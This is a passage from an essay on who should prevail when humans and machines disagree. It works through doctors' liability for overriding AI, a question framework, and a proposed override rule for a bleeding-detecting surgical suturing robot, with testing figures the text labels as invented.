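Full responsibility made almost no difference, while the reminder at the moment of disagreement helped significantly. The low score for equal responsibility may be due to chance. Each group had only 24 doctors, so all of these results need repeating, and nobody in the experiment could be sued. But the results suggest that doctors gain more from a reason to reconsider a particular case than from a general warning that they will be held to account.

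The mock jurors' verdicts allow a rough estimate of how real liability might affect her. Suppose that a wrong decision does harm H to the patient, and that losing a lawsuit would cost the doctor S. She would lose with probability a if she wrongly followed the machine, and with probability b if she wrongly overrode it. If p is the probability that she is right and the machine is wrong, overriding is better for her and the patient taken together when p(H + aS) is greater than (1 − p)(H + bS), which means when:

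p > (H + bS) / (2H + (a + b)S)

If the doctor considers only the patient, she should override whenever p is above 50%. In the brain-scan experiment, a was about 0.50 and b about 0.75. With those values, her threshold rises to 54% if she gives the lawsuit the same weight as the patient's injury, and to 60% if she considers only the lawsuit. Liability would then deter her from some close overrides that would benefit her patients, but not from those in which she was confident.

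The effect is larger when one of the mistakes is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose the AI flags a scan, missing a bleed is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, and nobody sues over a second scan. For the patient's sake, the doctor should order the second scan if the chance of a bleed is above 1%. If she also considers the lawsuit, and again gives it as much weight as the injury, she will order the scan if the chance is above 0.6%.

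These are only estimates, and they assume that every harmful mistake leads to a lawsuit. To find out what doctors really do, a hospital would need the same records as for a deferral rule, plus each doctor's final decision and her confidence in her first opinion. If doctors often gave up first opinions of a kind that proved right more often than the machine's, they would be overriding too little. If they kept overriding the machine in a kind of case where it was usually right, they would be overriding too much. (When one mistake is worse than the other, the hospital would have to weight them accordingly.)

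Such records would still not show that liability was the cause, since a doctor may give way because she is tired or trusts the software too much. A group of hospitals could test this by promising, in randomly chosen departments, to pay any damages and not to discipline doctors who recorded their reasons for an override. If the protected doctors then overrode the software more often, fear of liability had been holding them back. It had been suppressing good judgment if most of the additional overrides were right, and preventing mistakes if most were wrong.

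Researchers cannot answer the question from lawsuits alone, because a correct override seldom leads to one. Likewise, a driver who rightly overrides her car's automatic braking has no crash to report. Researchers would need the car's record of who was in control during near misses as well as collisions.

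## How to write the rules for a shared decision

Anyone who brings a machine into a shared decision has to settle beforehand who prevails when the human and the machine disagree. None of the six views fits every decision, so it is better to start from the particular decision and ask the questions on which the views differ.

### Six questions about one decision

| Question | Answer | View it favours |
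|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Less than a person needs to understand and act | The robot may take over |
| | Minutes or more | The affected person or a third party decides |
| Can anyone undo the act? | No | The robot may refuse while people look again |
| | Yes, easily | The machine acts, and people can challenge the result |
| Who is more reliable in this kind of case, and how does anyone know? | Checked records favour one side | Whoever is more often right decides |
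| | Nobody has good records | The human has the last word |
| Is the dispute about facts or aims? | Facts | Whoever is more often right, or an arbiter, decides |
| | Aims | The affected person decides |
| Who bears the harm? | One competent person | That person decides |
| | People who are not there to speak | A third party, such as a regulator, sets limits in advance |
| Can people notice the machine's error in time? | Yes | The human has the last word, because she can use it |
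| | No | A third party tests the machine first |

The answers often favour different views, and they should be considered in order rather than counted like votes. Time comes first because it can rule views out. If a decision must be made in four seconds, neither a patient nor an arbiter can make it. Aims come next, because a record of accuracy cannot settle what the aim should be. Reliability should settle only the questions that time and aims leave open.

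The questions apply to each decision a machine makes rather than to the machine as a whole. A delivery robot at a blocked door might take another route, which anyone can reverse, or push the door open, which could injure someone behind it. The robot can choose another route itself and let people object afterwards, but it should not push the door until a person has checked whether anyone is there.

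Only records from similar cases count as evidence of reliability. If a manufacturer's software recognizes 99% of bleeds on videos from other hospitals, that does not show it is better than a particular surgeon at the operations she performs.

### What surgical robots can do by themselves

Suppose a surgical robot is sewing up a cut in a patient's intestine by itself. Its software detects bleeding near the wound and the robot stops, but the supervising surgeon orders it to continue. Hospitals do not yet have robots that work this way.

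Robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). A surgeon controls every movement of most surgical robots, but others carry out a plan that a clinician has approved, under supervision. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, describes machines that mill bone to fit an implant, reshape the eye with lasers or aim radiation at a target in the brain. Bone and an eye held in place stay still enough for a robot to follow such a plan, but an intestine moves and changes shape.

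*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023 by how much they can do alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* uses the same scale and puts 86% of cleared robots at the lowest level, where the surgeon has complete control, and 6% at the level where a robot can perform a whole task under supervision.

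Research robots can do more. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University removed a dead pig's gallbladder largely by itself, though surgeons gave it some spoken instructions, as heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports. ZME Science notes that a dead pig's organs do not bleed or move with the animal's breathing, so the experiment did not test the problem in the example. An earlier robot from the same laboratory had operated on a live pig in 2022, but needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

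Sewing is particularly hard for robots. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SutureBot*, tested several programs on a practice pad. One of the better programs pushed the needle through both sides of the wound in nine of ten attempts and pulled the thread through in seven. When it failed a step, people reset the robot before the next step. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a robot had the easier job of helping with the thread while a surgeon sewed, and together they completed 23 of 25 stitches.

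*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the work closest to the example. A robot trained on recordings of a surgeon's instruments removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, cutting tissue with an electric current. It worked alone for 15 to 34 seconds in each of those three. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. The surgeon also had to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached, because the software's estimate matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it began, and the surgeon finished by hand.

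### Applying the questions to the bleeding

In the invented case, a slow ooze leaves the surgeon a minute or more to look, while a torn artery may leave only seconds. She can cut out a badly placed stitch, which leaves holes in the tissue, but she cannot undo the harm from heavy blood loss. Nobody has records that compare this robot with this surgeon. Whether blood is flowing is a question of fact, but how much risk to accept for a shorter operation depends partly on the patient's aims. The patient bears the harm and will be unconscious during the operation, so the surgeon must ask her beforehand. The surgeon can usually catch a false alarm by looking at the screen, unless the camera itself has failed.

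Given these answers, the robot should refuse briefly and then let the surgeon decide. It should stop long enough for her to look, because a missed bleed could do lasting harm. Her decision should then prevail, because there is no evidence that the robot is more reliable and she may know something it doesn't. For example, she may know that the next stitch will close the bleeding vessel, in which case the refusal prolongs the bleeding and so has to be short.

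This robot stops only its own sewing and leaves the surgeon free to use her hands, whereas the surgical robot in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* interrupts the surgeon's own stitches. Mirsky also explains why it is hard to let machines disobey in surgery. A surgeon pursues several levels of goals at once, few rules are clear-cut, and the results of a choice may appear late. Mirsky thinks these conditions encourage designers to prefer compliance.

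### The parts of a complete rule

"The surgeon may override the robot" is only a fragment of a rule. It leaves open, for example, what the robot should do if she says nothing. A complete rule has nine parts:

- **Trigger:** what the robot must detect before the rule applies. "Danger" is too vague, while "a spreading patch of fresh blood within two centimetres of the wound" is something engineers can test.
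- **Scope:** which actions the rule covers. The robot may hold back its own next stitch but may not block the surgeon's hands.
- **People:** who may override, and who replaces the surgeon if she cannot respond.
- **Means:** the pedal, spoken order or movement that counts as an override.
- **Silence and lost contact:** what happens if nobody answers or data stops arriving.
- **Return of control:** when the robot may start again, and who restarts it.
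- **Record:** what the system saves, including orders and the time of each.
- **Review:** who examines the record, and how soon.
- **Change:** who may alter the rule, and what tests the new version must pass.

Makers can find wording for many of these parts in existing standards. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories: sharing information, control, decision support, safety, monitoring performance, and the basic capabilities and authority of each team member. The categories contain 21 narrower types, such as safe modes and changes of mode.

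Several of the quoted requirements apply directly to the suturing robot. Under a NASA standard, a robot must tell its operator about mode changes in safety-critical work. If it passes a safety threshold, it must protect itself and others or ask the operator to take control. US aviation regulations require warnings to reach at least two senses. A Federal Aviation Administration standard calls for systems to show whether the human or the machine should perform an operation at a given time. None of these specifies how long a robot may keep refusing an order.

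Some wording also needs changing before it suits an operating theatre. Mavridou and colleagues quote an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requirement that, after a failure, someone must deliberately restart a robot from outside the space it shares with people. In a factory, this gives workers a chance to move away. A patient cannot leave the operating table, so the surgeon should move the instruments away from tissue before restarting the robot.

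Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources. Only four concerned overriding or shutting down a robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from a failure. Only one of the 76 health care requirements fell under safety, and it concerned overrides. The researchers chose sources to cover different fields rather than at random, so the counts are only a rough guide. But they suggest that designers write least about situations where people and machines are most likely to conflict.

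The five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed questioned the assumption that the human always controls the robot. They thought a robot may sometimes need to guide people or temporarily overrule them, especially under time pressure. In the taxonomy, the human's override is still the last safeguard when automatic ones fail.

Surgical robots have their own international standard, IEC 80601-2-77. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes separate guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy. The guidance divides a machine's work into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. These four functions are a good way to define what a rule covers. When the suturing robot detects blood, it is monitoring. The surgeon then selects the response, and the robot or the surgeon executes it.

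A rule must also define "stop". IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds: cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping with the power left on. A robot that pauses mid-stitch should keep its power on so it can hold the needle still. An emergency stop has to cut the power eventually, so the pause and the emergency stop need separate controls.

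### A rule for the suturing robot

The times in this rule are invented, and a hospital would have to test them.

| Stage and situation | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** the patient is choosing | Nothing | The surgeon explains which steps the robot performs, what she does meanwhile and how she can overrule it. The patient may refuse the robot |
| **Before:** the team prepares | Tests its camera, alarms and pedal | The surgeon names a colleague in the room who can take over |
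| **During:** the robot detects bleeding | Pauses, holds the needle still, marks the spot on the screen and gives an alert by sound and vibration | The surgeon looks |
| **During:** she orders it to continue | Waits until she has held down a pedal for two seconds with the spot in view, then continues | She confirms or gives another order |
| **During:** the same spot triggers the alarm again | Shows the mark but pauses only if the bleeding has increased | After three false alarms, she may switch off pausing for the rest of the operation |
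| **During:** she takes the instruments | Yields at once | She works by hand until she restarts the robot |
| **During:** nobody responds for ten seconds | Stays still and calls the named colleague | The colleague takes over |
| **During:** camera or position data is over a second old | Holds still and refuses to continue | The team works by hand and restarts the robot only after checking it |
| **After:** every operation | Saves the video, sensor data, alarms and orders | A surgeon who took no part reviews every override and a random sample of other operations |
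| **After:** the review finds a fault | Stays out of use if the fault is dangerous | The hospital and manufacturer change the rule and repeat the tests |

The first row follows Chappell and Teven's *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (2023), which discusses an imaginary patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation. Chappell and Teven say the surgeon must explain when those parts occur and what she herself will be doing, and admit that she cannot know exactly how the software reaches its decisions. If the patient still prefers the standard operation, the surgeon should perform it or refer her to someone who can, even if the robot would probably give a better result. The surgeon should also use this conversation to ask about the patient's aims, such as how she would feel about a larger incision if bleeding became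 hard to control.

The pedal is a soft protection, but the surgeon can't overcome it by reflex. Yee and colleagues' robot had similar conditions on its own most dangerous action, switching on the cutting current. The software had to request the current twice in a row, with the instrument's jaw closed and an operator's safety switch set to allow it, among other requirements.

Whether the pedal is worth the delay depends on how often the surgeon is wrong. Suppose she orders the robot to continue after 100 alarms, has overlooked a real bleed in ten of these cases, and catches seven of them by looking again. If each confirmation takes four seconds, the total delay is 400 seconds, or about 57 seconds for each bleed she catches. If she has overlooked a bleed in only one case out of 1,000, the delay rises to about an hour and a half per bleed caught, and she will probably learn to press the pedal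 without looking.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a standard way of reporting harmful events in robotic surgery. A single hospital might see a fault once in ten years and take it for bad luck. If hospitals reported such events in the same form, a regulator could see that the fault had occurred in several places.

### A false alarm, an inattentive surgeon and a failed sensor

In the first case, the robot mistakes old blood in rinsing fluid for a fresh bleed and pauses. The surgeon looks, holds down the pedal, and the robot continues after a delay of a few seconds. Without the row about repeated alarms, the same fluid could stop the robot again after every stitch, much as MCAS kept restarting after the Lion Air pilots had countered it. Letting the surgeon switch off the pausing is risky because a real bleed might follow three false alarms, so the rule keeps the mark on the screen even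 when pausing is off.

Now suppose the bleed is real, but the surgeon is talking to the anaesthetist and says "continue" without looking. The robot waits for her to press the pedal. If she doesn't press it within ten seconds, the robot calls her colleague. It does not try to clamp the vessel itself, because a badly placed clamp could injure the intestine and someone in the room can act. There would be a case for letting the robot take over if robots later proved reliable at clamping and ten seconds turned out to be too long for some bleeds.

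The rule works less well if she presses the pedal out of habit, and it doesn't work at all if the robot misses the bleed too, because there is then no disagreement to trigger it. Yet much current work relies on an attentive supervisor. *STITCH 2.0* (2025) describes an approach called augmented dexterity, in which a robot performs a small task such as suturing while a surgeon stands ready to take over at once. A surgeon in that position may stop paying attention, as Uber's safety driver did. One remedy is to give the surgeon part of the work in each stitch. In SutureBot, for example, a person marks where the needle should enter and leave, so a surgeon doing this has to look at the wound every time.

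A failed sensor is the hardest case. If the camera picture freezes, the screen can keep showing a clean wound while blood collects around it. The surgeon sees the same picture as the robot and has no reason to object, so the robot must check how old its data is and treat old data as missing.

In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used robot arms by remote control to free a live pig's gallbladder. During 32.5 minutes of robotic work, data on the state of the robot beside the animal stalled for 3.7 minutes, until someone restarted the software. The surgeon in the invented case therefore cannot order the robot to continue while it has no current data, even with the pedal, though she can still use her hands. This limit resembles Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal that nobody may override a refusal when the task is impossible.

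The remaining failure is a camera that sends fresh pictures in the wrong colours, so the data looks current but the bleeding may not show. A second sensor of another kind, such as a blood pressure monitor, could reveal heavy bleeding, but would probably reveal a small bleed too late to help.

### Testing the rule before use

A hospital needs to test the rule before a real bleed, which it can do by staging disagreements in a simulator, including cases where the robot is right, where the surgeon is right, and where both are wrong. The surgeons should not know which is which. The simulation also needs the distractions of a real operation, including other alarms. Boeing's tests of MCAS were misleading because they left out other alarms.

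In these tests, the robot has to act and deal with the results. Yee and colleagues found that a robot's scores on recorded operations can improve while it becomes less safe. As they allowed more of the robot's vision software to adapt during training, its average error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the point where an instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

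They also noticed that a robot that does nothing never makes this error. In the same way, a suturing robot that pauses constantly will never miss a bleed, so testers must count wrong interventions as well as missed ones. These are invented results from 400 simulated operations, 100 of them with a bleed:

| What happened | Number of operations |
|---|---|
| Bleed: the robot paused and the surgeon treated it | 90 |
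| Bleed: the robot paused and the surgeon wrongly overrode it | 6 |
| Bleed: the robot missed it but the surgeon noticed | 3 |
| Bleed: both missed it | 1 |
| No bleed: the robot paused wrongly | 12 |
| No bleed: the robot kept sewing | 288 |

Under the rule, seven of 100 bleeds went untreated. If surgeons working with a robot that never pauses leave 20 out of 100 untreated, the rule prevents 13 of those cases. The table also shows that a better way of confirming orders might have saved six more patients, while a perfect bleeding detector would have saved at most one.

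Bleeds are rarer in real operations than in simulated ones. If one operation in 100 has such a bleed, then over 10,000 operations the rule would prevent 13 untreated bleeds and cause 396 wrong pauses, or about 30 wrong pauses for each untreated bleed prevented. At ten seconds per pause, that is five minutes of delay for each one prevented. This is probably acceptable, but it would not be if each wrong pause could tear the tissue.

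Testers should set their limits before they see the results, as Yee and colleagues did. They required their software to have a rate of wrongly switching on the cutting current of no more than 5%, and to miss no more than 30% of the moments when it should have switched it on. On recordings it had not trained on, the rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The stricter limit on wrongly switching on the current makes sense because a burn is worse than a delay. For a pause, the limit on misses should be stricter, since a missed bleed is usually worse than an unnecessary stop.

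The hospital also has to check that people can override the robot in the time the rule allows. Checking the average time is not enough, because surgeons could take three seconds on average while one in ten takes 12 and misses a five-second limit. If 59 randomly chosen surgeons all manage it within five seconds, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such surgeons would. They should run this test after half an hour of uneventful sewing, when attention has faded, rather than right after the instructions. Yee and colleagues' trial does not show whether surgeons can override the robot in time, because the surgeon did not have to touch the instruments in any of the three successful runs.

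Summarizing all this takes more than one figure. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, calls for a scorecard that covers technical performance, quality of movement, safety and clinical results. A robot with excellent stitches could then still fail for wrong interventions.

After the simulator tests, the hospital could run the bleeding detector silently during ordinary operations. The software would record when it would have paused the robot, and reviewers would compare this with what the surgeon saw and did. This would show how often the detector raises false alarms on living tissue without exposing patients to wrong pauses. It would not show how surgeons respond to a pause, so a second surgeon with no other job should watch the first operations in which the robot is allowed to pause.
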